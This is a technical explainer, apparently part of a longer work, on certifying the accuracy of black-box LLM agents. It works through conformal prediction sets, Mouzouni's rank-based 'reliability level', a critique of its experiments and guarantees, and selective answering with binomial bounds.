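A company with black-box access cannot see its agent's probabilities, but it can count how often each answer appears over repeated runs. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) built conformal scores from these counts. They calculated that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 runs. But the method depends only on the order of the scores, so they suggest closer to 30 runs. Many answers have the same frequency after so few runs, so to separate them, they also used how much the replies to a question vary and how similar each reply is to the most frequent one.

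On trivia questions with the model Llama-2-13b and a target of 75%, their sets contained the right answer 75.3% of the time and averaged 1.43 answers. The standard method, which uses the model's internal probabilities, averaged 1.59, so lacking access to them did not worsen the results in this test.

Mouzouni uses a simpler score and ignores the frequencies themselves. The score of a calibration input is the rank of the correct answer in the list of answer groups, ordered by how often each appeared. It is 1 if the most frequent answer is correct and 2 if the runner-up is. If several answers are acceptable, the best-placed one counts, and if no run gave a correct answer, the score is infinity. The cut-off, which Mouzouni calls M*, is

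$$M^{*} = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores and the brackets mean rounding up. Every test input then gets its M* most frequent answers as a prediction set.

If k is larger than n, no k-th score exists and M* is infinite. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration inputs for a 90% target and fewer than 99 for a 99% target, so the company's 100 tickets are barely enough to attempt 99%.

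Su and colleagues gave conformal guarantees without access to a model's internals two years before Mouzouni, who describes this score as the first to do so. They also gave an infinite score to correct answers that never appeared. Mouzouni's new contributions are using ranks alone and deriving a single number from them.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses the rank of the test input's score, $s_{n+1}$, which exists but is unknown because the test input has no label. Suppose we sort all n + 1 scores from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random. If the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, the test score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. It therefore lands among the first k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

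Whenever that happens, at most k − 1 calibration scores come before the test score, so the k-th smallest calibration score is at least as large. That score is M*. Hence

$$P(s_{n+1} \le M^{*}) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha,$$

and if M* is finite, a score of M* or less means that a correct answer is among the M* most frequent ones. If M* is infinite, the inequality is true but empty. Only a set of all possible answers would be sure to contain the correct one, and the agent's runs do not supply such a set.

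The argument makes no assumption about how the agent errs. The agent may repeat the same mistakes on every run, and the runs on one input may depend on each other, as long as the company treats calibration and test inputs in exactly the same way, with the same prompt, number of runs and grouping.

If no two scores are equal, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it is very close to the target. When the scores are ranks, most of them equal 1, and coverage can be well above the target.

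### Ten tickets worked by hand

Suppose the company has only ten labelled tickets and runs its agent ten times on each.

| Ticket | Answers and number of runs | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time until refund | 5 days (8), 10 days (2) | 5 days | 1 |
| 2. Length of warranty | 2 years (10) | 2 years | 1 |
| 3. Delivery to Norway | yes (6), no (4) | yes | 1 |
| 4. Change of address | before dispatch (7), never (3) | before dispatch | 1 |
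| 5. Two vouchers on one order | no (10) | no | 1 |
| 6. Invoice by post | on request (9), no (1) | on request | 1 |
| 7. Repair abroad | no (8), yes (2) | no | 1 |
| 8. Expiry of gift card | 12 months (5), 24 months (3), never (2) | 24 months | 2 |
| 9. Restocking fee | 10% (5), none (3), 15% (2) | 15% | 3 |
| 10. Return after 45 days | no (10) | yes | ∞ |

The vote on ticket 3 was much closer than on ticket 2, but both get the same score because a rank does not reflect the margin. On ticket 10, the agent repeated the outdated 30-day rule in every run. That agreement does not improve the score, because the score depends on the label.

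In order, the scores are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, ∞. For a target of 80%, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth score is 3, so M* = 3 and the company would receive the three most frequent answers to each new ticket. For 70%, k = 8 and M* = 2. For 90%, k = 10 and M* is infinite, so no list of the agent's answers is long enough.

A support desk cannot send a customer three answers and let the customer choose. It wants to know how high the target can go while the most frequent answer is still enough on its own. M* equals 1 as long as k is at most 7, because seven scores are 1. That requires 11 × (1 − α) to be at most 7, so the highest possible target is 7/11, or 63.6%. This is the reliability level. In general,

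$$\text{reliability level} = \frac{\text{number of calibration inputs with score } 1}{n+1}.$$

The reliability level is thus the accuracy of the most frequent answer on the calibration set, after adding one imaginary input that the agent gets wrong. The extra failure lowers 70% to 63.6% for ten tickets, but hardly changes the level for 500. It also limits how high the level can go, so an agent with a perfect record gets 90.9% from ten inputs and 98.0% from 50.

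If the most frequent answer is correct on 90 of the company's 100 tickets, the reliability level is 90/101, or 89.1%. The exact binomial bound for the same count was 83.6%. The level is higher because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so it is a weaker claim than its name suggests.

### Checking only the top answer

To score ticket 9, someone has to know that 15% is the correct fee. Mouzouni also proposes a quicker check, in which a person sees the input and the agent's most frequent answer and marks the answer right or wrong. If it is right, the score is 1; otherwise the score is higher, but this check doesn't show by how much.

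This is enough for the reliability level, which depends only on the number of ones. With spot-checks alone, the company would still get 7/11 from its ten tickets. But it could not tell whether the correct answers to tickets 8, 9 and 10 ranked second, third or not at all, so it could not compute M* for an 80% target and would know only that M* is greater than 1.

Mouzouni estimates that each check takes seconds. That may be true of school mathematics, but checking a support reply can require looking up the order and the current policy. The experiments used answer keys, unit tests and a judge model instead of human spot checks, so they do not test the estimate.

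Cohorte AI, a company with which Mouzouni is affiliated, publishes an implementation of the whole procedure, *TrustGate*, in its documentation. The program replaces the spot-check with a fuller one, described in Cohorte AI's *Human Calibration*, in which the reviewer sees all the candidate answers in random order, without their frequencies, and picks an acceptable one or "none of these". The program then looks up the rank of the chosen answer, which gives a full score and therefore M*. Hiding the frequencies keeps the reviewer from simply trusting the agent's most frequent answer. If two candidates are acceptable and the reviewer picks the less frequent one, the score comes out too high and the level too low, which is the safer error.

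Anyone using the program should check its arithmetic, because a worked example in Cohorte AI's *Concepts* doesn't follow the formula printed just above it. The example has 49 correct top answers out of 50 and divides by 50 to get 98.0%. The formula divides by 51, which gives 96.1%.

Inputs marked "none of these" could cause a larger error. The guide gives them a score of infinity but then leaves them out of the label file that the user passes on for certification. If the program does not add them back as failures, the reliability level will be too high. Suppose the agent is right on 90 of 100 tickets and never finds the correct answer to the other ten. The level should be 90/101 = 89.1%, but without those ten tickets it would be 90/91 = 98.9%.

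The certified level describes the most frequent answer over K runs, so it may not hold if the company later runs its agent only once per query. Cohorte AI's *theaios-trustgate* has a mode that does this and attaches the certified level to the single reply. Mouzouni likewise treats repeated runs as a one-time expense of the evaluation. This is safe only if voting makes no difference. Voting lifted agent A in the previous section from 70% to about 90%, so a level near 90% would be badly wrong for its single replies. The company should either vote on live tickets too or calibrate with K = 1.

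### The experiments

Mouzouni tested the procedure on the five benchmarks described in the previous section. The main experiments used K = 10 runs per question and a coverage target of 90%. GPT-4.1 answered all five benchmarks. Its smaller versions, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, answered GSM8K and MMLU. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small answered GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA.

All the tasks are single questions with single answers, so the results provide little evidence about agents that use tools or take a series of actions. The models are also old. OpenAI announced the GPT‑4.1 family in April 2025 in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, and newer models have since superseded it.

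The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, with shares in percent. "Never correct" is the share of test questions that none of 20 runs answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Calibration / test questions | M* | Coverage | Top answer correct | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 408 / 409 | 1 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 500 / 500 | 1 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 500 / 500 | 2 | 83.8 | 79.8 | 15.2 |
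| BigBench | 125 / 125 | 2 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| HumanEval | 82 / 82 | 2 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 26.8 |

Coverage reached the 90% target on only two benchmarks. Mouzouni attributes the shortfalls on the other three to questions that the model cannot answer, and this is largely right. If GPT-4.1 never writes a working program for 26.8% of the problems, no set chosen from its answers can contain a correct one for more than 73.2% of the problems.

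But the procedure should have returned an infinite M* to show that 90% is out of reach. On HumanEval, k is 75, so M* can be finite only if at least 75 of the 82 calibration problems have a working program. In the test half, only 60 of 82 had one. Mouzouni attributes the finite M* to each question having only a few distinct answers, but the definition assigns a score of infinity when the correct answer is missing, however many other answers there are. The experiments must have used a finite score instead, so the user incorrectly sees M* = 2.

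As evidence that the calibration works, Mouzouni reports coverage only on "solvable" questions, those with a correct answer in at least one of 20 runs. Coverage is at least 96% for GPT-4.1 on every benchmark. This is weak evidence. On HumanEval, the only answer groups are "pass" and "fail", so a set of two contains everything the ten runs produced. The reported 96.7% means that 58 of the 60 problems with a working program in 20 runs also had one in the first ten or so. Coverage would be nearly as high under any calibration that allowed two answers.

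Mouzouni also presents the size of the prediction set as a measure of how hard a question is. With rank scores, the cut-off is the same for every question, and a set is smaller only when the runs produced fewer distinct answers than the cut-off allows. On MMLU, M* was 2 and the average set had 1.11 answers, so set size mostly showed whether GPT-4.1 chose the same option in all ten runs, which it did on 89% of the questions.

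Scores that use the vote shares can meet a coverage target with fewer answers per question than rank scores. For GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, rank scores gave 96.0% coverage with 1.35 answers per question, while a score of 1 minus the correct answer's share of the votes gave 92.4% with 1.02. Mouzouni counts the higher coverage in favour of ranks, but a user who asked for 90% would get it from the vote-share score with almost no extra answers to read.

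### Two coverage figures for MMLU

Mouzouni reports 83.8% coverage for GPT-4.1 on MMLU in the main results. Elsewhere in the same paper, coverage is 97.9% in a table that averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions, and 98.0% in a table that compares different scores. The model, number of runs and target are the same in all three cases, and Mouzouni does not explain the difference.

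The higher coverage figures conflict with the other results. If 15.2% of questions were never answered correctly, coverage cannot exceed 84.8%. GPT-4.1-nano has the same problem, with a reported coverage of about 94% although 26.2% of questions were never answered correctly. Perhaps the two later analyses left out such questions. The 83.8% figure is the one to use because it fits the other numbers.

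The results for a sixth model, GPT-5 mini, also contain an impossible value. Mouzouni reports M* = 4 and an average of 2.43 answers per set on HumanEval, where a set can have at most two members.

### The reliability levels

Mouzouni computed a reliability level for 15 combinations of model and benchmark. They range from 66.5% to 96.8%.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
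|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.8 | – | – | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 96.0 | 89.8 | 95.4 | 93.8 |
| MMLU | 83.4 | 81.6 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| BigBench | 75.4 | – | – | – | – |
| HumanEval | 69.9 | – | – | – | – |

These figures avoid the trouble with infinite scores, since a missing answer does not count as a one. They are also steadier than M*. GPT-4.1-nano's most frequent answer was correct on 450 of the 500 GSM8K calibration questions, and M* = 1 would have required 451. One more correct answer would therefore have halved the maximum size of every prediction set, but it would have moved the reliability level by only 0.2 points. Over the 100 random splits, M* was 1 in 82 and 2 in the rest.

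Mouzouni concludes that within each model family, less capable models have lower reliability levels. On GSM8K, though, GPT-4.1-mini scores higher than GPT-4.1. The difference is seven questions out of 500 and could easily be chance, which is a reason not to rank models by small differences in the level.

For GPT-4.1, the reliability level is higher than the accuracy on the test questions in two of five cases. The level is 83.4% and the accuracy 79.8% on MMLU, and they are 69.9% and 64.6% on HumanEval. Gaps of this size could also be due to chance, but a company that took the level as the minimum accuracy to expect would have been wrong both times.

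The levels depend heavily on how Mouzouni ran the models. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a collection of test programs with published scores, lists GPT-4.1 at 90.2% on MMLU and 94.5% on HumanEval. Even GPT-4.1-nano gets 80.1% on MMLU there, about the same as the large model in Mouzouni's experiments. OpenAI asks the models to reason step by step before answering. Mouzouni mentions step-by-step reasoning only for GSM8K, and the runs averaged only 66 tokens (word fragments) of output. The models therefore probably answered most other questions directly.

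Different prompts may not explain the whole gap on HumanEval. A score of 94.5% means about nine failures across all 164 problems, yet Mouzouni found 22 problems in the test half alone that GPT-4.1 did not solve in 20 attempts. The model must be able to solve most of those 22, so the failures may come from the prompt, the program that extracts the code from a reply, or the way the tests ran. Mouzouni calls the share of problems unsolved in all 20 attempts a "capability gap" and writes that a deployment requirement of 90% would rule out GPT-4.1 for this task. A company that got the same result should first read some of the failed programs, because the fault may be in its own software.

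## What the reliability level guarantees

The reliability level is an estimate, with a small downward correction, of how often the most frequent answer will be correct on new inputs, and it is often higher than the true rate. Mouzouni nevertheless describes it as a lower bound, and Cohorte AI tells users of its program that at a level of 94.6%, "the model's top answer is correct for at least 94.6% of questions". A company with 90 correct answers out of 100 would get a level of 89.1%, but it should not promise its customers that at least 89.1% of answers will be correct.

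### How often the level is too high

Let p be the true rate at which the agent's most frequent answer is correct, and let S be the number of correct ones among n calibration inputs. The level is S/(n + 1), which equals the calibration accuracy S/n multiplied by n/(n + 1). Its average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S}{n+1}\right] = \frac{np}{n+1} = p - \frac{p}{n+1}.$$

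The reliability level is on average slightly below the true rate, by less than one percentage point for n = 100. This holds for any agent and requires only exchangeability.

But the company has only one calibration set. Suppose the true rate is 90%. The level is too high whenever staff mark at least 91 of the 100 answers as correct, since 91/101 is 90.1%. If the tickets are independent, this happens 45% of the time. In about 6% of cases, staff mark 95 or more as correct and the level is at least 94.1%. Collecting more labels reduces the size of the overshoot but not how often it happens. With 1,000 calibration tickets, the level is usually within a percentage point of the true rate, but it is still too high 48% of the time. A 95% confidence lower bound is too high at most 5% of the time.

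Mouzouni recommends deploying an agent only if its reliability level reaches a required figure. If a company requires 90%, an agent with a true rate of 88% has a 23% chance of getting the necessary 91 correct answers out of 100. The exact binomial bound reaches 90% only with 96 correct answers, which the same agent has a 0.5% chance of getting. But an agent with a true rate of 95% has only a 44% chance of getting 96 or more, so a company that wants to pass such agents reliably needs more than 100 labels.

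A perfect record on a small calibration set is especially easy to misread. Cohorte's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets a minimum of 50 calibration questions, and Cohorte's *How We Certify AI Reliability With One Number* shows a sample certificate with a level of 98.0% and no errors on the test questions. Answering 50 out of 50 questions correctly would give that level, but the exact lower bound for that record is 94.2%. An agent with a true rate of 96% has a 13% chance of answering all 50 correctly and receiving the 98.0% certificate.

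In response to comparisons with ordinary accuracy scores, Mouzouni says that coverage concerns whether a reliability claim is valid, while point estimates with confidence intervals "remain useful" for estimating the share of correct answers. This distinction makes sense for a prediction set with several answers, but when the set has only one, its coverage is the accuracy of that answer, so the confidence interval is the right tool for both purposes. When an alternative score falls just short of its target, Mouzouni correctly explains that conformal coverage holds on average over random splits and that a single split can miss the target. The same is true of the reliability level.

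### A target chosen after seeing the data

Mouzouni argues for a lower bound by applying the coverage theorem from the previous section with α set to 1 minus the reliability level. But the theorem requires the user to fix α before looking at the calibration data, and this α comes from that data.

For example, suppose the correct answer is the most frequent one on 88% of tickets and among the top two on 95%. The company sets a 90% target and draws 100 calibration tickets. In 23% of such draws, the top answer is correct on at least 91 tickets, so M* is 1 and the true coverage is 88%, below the target. In the other 77%, M* is at least 2 and coverage is at least 95%. Average coverage is therefore above 90%, because the larger sets make up for the lucky draws. With the reliability level, the company always sends one answer, so after a lucky draw it claims a higher level and has no larger sets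 on other draws to make up for it.

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, warn that coverage guarantees are no longer valid if the target depends on the data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, compare choosing the target this way to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. In their example, a method with a 99% target gives a doctor a list of seven diagnoses. The doctor would prefer the list of three that a 98% target gives, but switching after seeing both lists invalidates the guarantee. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the same mistake in significance testing, where analysts report the strictest of the levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that their result meets.

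Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's repair is to make the guarantee hold for every target at once. For each possible cut-off, the calibration scores show what share of inputs fall at or below it. A simultaneous confidence band puts a lower limit under all these shares together, so that with 95% probability none of the limits is too high. The user can then look at the whole band and pick any cut-off. One simple band subtracts the same margin everywhere,

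$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the band fails somewhere. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 13.6 percentage points. The company would have to lower its 90% to 76.4%, compared with 83.6% from the exact bound.

The other repair uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that has an average of at most 1 if a hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that a candidate answer is the correct one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, divide the score that the test input would then have by the average of all n + 1 scores:

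$$E = \frac{s_{n+1}}{\frac{1}{n+1}\left(s_1 + \dots + s_n + s_{n+1}\right)}.$$

Under exchangeability, this ratio averages 1 for the correct answer. The chance that it reaches 1/α is then at most α, so the method can discard every candidate whose ratio is at least 1/α. Conformal prediction usually fixes α and lets the size of the set vary, but Gauthier and his co-authors fix the size and let α vary.

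The reliability level turns out to be a special case of this method. Give each ticket a score of 0 if the top answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and let w be the number of wrong top answers in the calibration set. Every candidate other than the top answer then has an e-value of (n + 1)/(w + 1). The smallest α that discards them all is (w + 1)/(n + 1), and 1 minus this is exactly the reliability level. So the level does have a guarantee that allows for choosing α afterwards, though it is not the one that Mouzouni cites. If q is the true error rate of the top answer and α* is the error rate that the level implies, then

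$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q}{\alpha^{*}}\right] \le 1.$$

The true error rate divided by the claimed one, α, thus averages at most 1 over all possible calibration sets. For most uses of the method, concluding from this that the error rate is at most the average α requires an approximation. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a condition under which no approximation is needed. The reliability level meets this condition when the tickets are independent, because the true error rate of the top answer is then the same whatever α the calibration set produces.

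This guarantee rules out a procedure that often makes wildly optimistic claims, but it allows one that is slightly too optimistic half the time. It also gives only a weak confidence bound. The ratio of the true error rate to the claimed one is nonnegative and averages at most 1, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is therefore at most 20 times the claimed one. After 50 correct answers out of 50, this gives a lower bound on reliability of about 61%, compared with 94.2% from the exact method. After 90 out of 100, it gives no useful bound, since 20 times the claimed error rate of 10.9% is more than 100%. Outside this special case, sets built from e-values also tend to be slightly larger than ordinary ones with the same fixed target, as Gauthier and colleagues (2026) acknowledge. *Axioms for validity* (2026) notes that researchers are still uncertain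 whether the average ratio is the right way to extend error guarantees to levels chosen from the data.

The company needs neither repair. If it decides beforehand to send only the most frequent answer, the size of the set is fixed and only one proportion is unknown, so the binomial bound applies. Even if it wants to decide afterwards whether to show its staff one, two or three answers, it can compute three exact bounds and allow each a third of the 5% error. The bound for the top answer would then be 81.7%, still well above the 76.4% from the band.

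Comparing agents involves a similar choice. Mouzouni notes that a calibration set can be reused across agents, and suggests checking which models reach a required level. If the company tries five agents that each have a true rate of 88%, at least one will reach the 90% level about 72% of the time if their results are independent, and somewhat less often if they tend to fail on the same tickets. Dividing the 5% by the number of agents fixes this too.

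### Tied scores and the promised gap

Mouzouni claims that coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1), and that the reliability level differs from coverage on the test inputs by no more than the same amount. With 500 calibration questions, this bound would be 0.2 percentage points, which is far more precise than any survey of 500 people.

This limit holds only if no two scores are equal, but most rank scores are tied. Mouzouni's main theorem includes the condition, but the later theorem about the gap omits it. On GSM8K, 474 of GPT-4.1's 500 calibration scores were 1. The cut-off M* is therefore 1 for every target up to 94.6%, so a user who asks for 70% coverage receives the same answers as one who asks for 90%. Actual coverage was 95.6%, or 5.6 points above the 90% target, a gap 28 times the promised maximum. The extra coverage does no harm, but the target is then a poor guide to how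 often the answers are right.

The average reliability level lies within 1/(n + 1) of the true rate, as the formula above shows, but a single level can be much further away. The table compares GPT-4.1's levels with the accuracy of its most frequent answer on the test questions. It also gives the exact 95% lower bound for the same calibration results. Gaps are in percentage points, and the other figures are in percent.

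| Benchmark | Reliability level | Test accuracy | Gap | Promised maximum gap | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.8 | 97.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 95.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 92.9 |
| MMLU | 83.4 | 79.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 80.6 |
| BigBench | 75.4 | 76.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 68.9 |
| HumanEval | 69.9 | 64.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 61.4 |

All five gaps are larger than promised, and ordinary chance is enough to explain them.

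On MMLU, even the exact bound is above the test accuracy. The bound applies to the whole pool of questions from which the calibration set came, and the test half can be harder than the pool by chance. Across all 1,000 MMLU questions, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was correct on 81.7%, which is above the bound of 80.6% but below the level of 83.4%. The level is also above the pool's accuracy on HumanEval, which is 67.7%, but not on the other three benchmarks. The exact bound is below the pool's accuracy on all five.

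### When the agent never finds the answer

The coverage theorem holds for any agent, however bad, a property Mouzouni calls "bias immunity." For a very bad agent, it holds only because M* may be infinite. Mouzouni considers an infinite M* an honest report of failure, which is correct as long as the user reads it as a refusal to certify.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate how much coverage an agent's answers can reach. They define a minimum risk level, which is the probability that none of the agent's K runs on a new input gives an acceptable answer. No way of choosing among the runs can fail less often than this. They estimate it as

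$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i,$$

where $l_i$ is 1 if no run on calibration input i gave an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. A user should compute this first and only then ask for coverage, because any target above $1-\alpha_l$ is out of reach.

In the previous section's example with ten tickets, the agent never found the correct answer to ticket 10, so the estimate is 1/11, or 9.1%. This is lower than the smallest miscoverage level that Li and colleagues' calibration rule can meet, because the rule adds 1 to the sum to allow for the test input failing too. That level is 2/11, or 18.2%, which agrees with the earlier calculation that 80% coverage was achievable and 90% was not. The difference is about one percentage point with 100 calibration inputs and negligible with thousands. The estimate also varies from one calibration set to the next.

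Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, drawing 20 answers per question. Coverage typically fell short of the target when they asked for a risk below $\alpha_l$, and was close to the target or higher above that point. Drawing more answers lowered the minimum risk, with diminishing returns, while a stricter standard for correctness raised it. They counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer, so their figures depend on the similarity threshold they chose.

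Mouzouni suggests comparing weak agents by something close to this, the smallest α for which M* is finite. Using it together with the reliability level, the company could work out how much it could gain by considering answers other than the top one. On HumanEval, for example, even a perfect method for choosing among GPT-4.1's 20 runs would have added fewer than nine points to the accuracy of its top answer.

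In the abstract and conclusion, Mouzouni emphasises coverage on "solvable" questions, which is above 93% in every experiment, rather than this limit. A question counts as solvable only if some run produced a correct answer. A prediction set can contain a correct answer only under the same condition, so this figure includes every success but leaves out many failures. It equals overall coverage divided by the share of solvable questions. On MMLU, 83.8% divided by 84.8% is 98.8%. Keeping only two answers per question therefore lost very few of the correct answers that 20 runs had found, but a user would still find a correct answer in only 83.8% of the sets.

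Mouzouni accepts that this coverage is only a diagnostic to compute afterwards, and recommends the reliability level for deployment decisions because, he says, nobody has seen all 20 runs at that stage. But the company could easily run its agent 20 times on a new ticket. It still wouldn't know whether the ticket was solvable, because it would need a label to recognise a correct answer among the 20.

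### Averages, groups and single inputs

Both the reliability level and the exact bound describe an average over all inputs. In the ticket stream described earlier, the agent is right on 95% of routine tickets and 60% of hard ones, for an overall rate of 88%. A certificate for 85% would be true of this stream, but the agent would still get 40% of hard tickets wrong.

Ye, Pan and Li measured such differences on GSM8K in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026). They drew five answers per question from a small Llama model, had another model score them, and used the average score to sort the questions into five equal groups by difficulty. With a target of 95% and the same cut-off for every question, coverage was 95.1% overall but 79.9% in the worst group.

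A certificate for each individual ticket would avoid this problem, but no method can provide a useful one without further assumptions. Suppose a method did guarantee, for every possible ticket, a set that contains the correct answer with 90% probability, and consider a question that only one customer in a million asks. The 100 calibration tickets almost certainly don't include it, so they look the same whether the correct answer is A or B, and the method treats the new ticket the same way in both cases. To keep the guarantee, the set must contain A about 90% of the time in case A is correct, and B just as often in case B is correct. The same applies to every other possible answer, so the method would have to return nearly all of them, which is useless. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla cite a proof of this kind of result by Barber and co-authors. An average guarantee is still possible because a mistake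 on such a rare question hardly changes the average. The argument against individual certificates applies to nearly all support tickets, since nearly every one is worded differently and is therefore rare in this sense.

Mouzouni lists this limitation and mentions guarantees for groups as a partial remedy. The simplest version is to calibrate each group separately. Suppose 80 of the company's 100 tickets are routine and 20 are hard, and the agent answers 76 of the routine tickets and 12 of the hard ones correctly.

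| Tickets | Correct answers | Reliability level | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 76 of 80 | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Hard | 12 of 20 | 57.1% | 39.4% |

Twenty tickets are too few to learn much about the hard group. If the company checked 100 hard tickets and found 60 correct answers, the bound would be about 51%. It can choose to check extra hard tickets as long as it draws them at random within the group and reports each group separately. It also has to be able to tell which group a new ticket belongs to without knowing the correct answer, so it can use a group like "tickets about refunds" but not "tickets that the agent gets wrong". The guarantee for each group is still only an average over the tickets in that group.

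Ye and colleagues use a more flexible method that lets the cut-off change gradually with difficulty. On GSM8K, it raised coverage in the worst group from 79.9% to 88.5%, still well short of 95%. One reason is that its guarantee applies to weighted averages that follow a smooth curve, not to each of the five groups. The comparison also overstates the method's advantage, because a much simpler rule that kept one top-scoring answer per question had 86.5% coverage in the worst group, while the new method needed 2.35 answers per question.

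Their results on trivia questions are more convincing. For these, they built two groups into the method and set a target of 75% coverage. A single cut-off gave 56.7% coverage in the worse group. A version of the new method with an added safety margin raised this to 74.6%, and the average number of answers rose from 1.08 to 1.32. They chose this grouping because it worked best of those they tried, so a company that picks its groups in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

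### A vote of ten runs and a single reply

An agent's single replies can be right much less often than its reliability level suggests. Suppose every ticket has two possible answers and the agent gives the right one on 80% of runs, whatever the ticket. The right answer gets at least six of ten votes 96.7% of the time and ties 2.6% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote is right on 98% of tickets. Given enough calibration tickets, this agent gets a reliability level of about 98%, even though one in five of its single replies is wrong.

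The level can also understate how often single replies are right. If the agent is right on 40% of runs for every such ticket, a vote of ten runs is right only 27% of the time.

Mouzouni correctly states that the reliability level applies to a model together with its exact settings, but this conflicts with the advice to pay for repeated runs only during the evaluation. The conflict hardly matters in Mouzouni's experiments because voting barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy.

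The company can measure the difference for its own agent without more runs or labels, because it already knows how many of the ten runs gave each answer. In the example with ten tickets, the most frequent answer was correct on seven, but only 63 of the 100 individual runs were correct. If staff had checked only the top answers, the company would still know that at least 58 runs were correct, because 58 runs gave the seven correct top answers. To certify single replies, it should pick one run at random from each calibration ticket and compute the exact bound from those runs.

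### Wording the certificate

Suppose the company draws its 100 calibration tickets at random from the 5,000 new ones, votes over ten runs on each, and finds 90 correct answers. It could then publish the following certificate:

> We drew 100 of 5,000 tickets at random and ran the agent ten times on each. Our staff judged the most frequent answer correct on 90 of them. With 95% confidence, the most frequent of ten answers is correct on at least 83.6% of the 5,000 tickets. This figure is an average over all tickets, so accuracy may be lower on some types. It applies only to this version of the agent, with the same prompt and the same way of grouping answers. It does not apply to replies from a single run.

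If the company also wants to publish the reliability level of 89.1%, it should call the figure an estimate and leave out "at least".

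## Deciding on each input whether to answer or defer

With 90 correct answers out of 100, the company could certify only 83.6% accuracy for its agent as a whole. If that is too low, the company can let the agent reply only when its runs on a ticket largely agree, and pass the other tickets to staff. It then certifies the error rate among the replies the agent sends.

This approach is called selective prediction. Let a(x) be the share of runs on ticket x that gave the most frequent answer. The agent answers if a(x) is at least some threshold θ and defers otherwise. The company wants to certify

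$$R(\theta)=\frac{P(\text{most frequent answer is wrong and } a(x)\ge\theta)}{P(a(x)\ge\theta)},$$

which is the error rate among answered tickets. Papers on the subject call the denominator "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction set, so "share answered" is a clearer name.

The company can compute the agreement on a new ticket without a label. It needs labels only to choose θ.

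### From calibration tickets to a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold with a guarantee. They worked with image classifiers and used the classifier's own scores as the signal, but any signal that ranks inputs will do. A simple version for the company has five steps:

1. Before looking at any labels, fix the highest acceptable error rate α, the accepted chance δ of a false certificate, and a short list of thresholds.
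2. Run the agent on the calibration tickets and record the agreement on each.
3. For each threshold, count the tickets that the agent would answer (m) and the wrong answers among them (w).
4. Compute an upper bound on each error rate, with a correction for the number of thresholds.
5. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, defer everything.

The upper bound is the value of b that solves

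$$\sum_{j=0}^{w}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

This is the exact binomial bound from before, applied to errors instead of successes. The number of tickets answered varies from one calibration set to the next, but the bound still holds because, given that number, the answered tickets are a random sample of those the agent would answer.

Suppose staff have now checked 200 tickets, and the most frequent of ten answers was wrong on 30 of them. The company considers five thresholds. Rates and bounds are in percent.

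| Runs that must agree | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound, δ = 5% | Upper bound, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 90 | 2 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| at least 9 | 120 | 4 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| at least 8 | 145 | 8 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| at least 7 | 164 | 14 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| at least 6 | 180 | 20 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 17.7 |

If the company had planned from the start to use only the threshold of nine, it could estimate an error rate of 3.3% and certify that the rate is at most 7.5%. That bound comes from the exact formula, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give 14.5% for the same counts.

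### Correcting for several thresholds

Each bound in the 5% column has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With five thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 25%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, splits the 5% equally, so that each bound has at most a 1% chance of being too low. The bound for 4 wrong answers out of 120 then rises from 7.5% to 9.4%.

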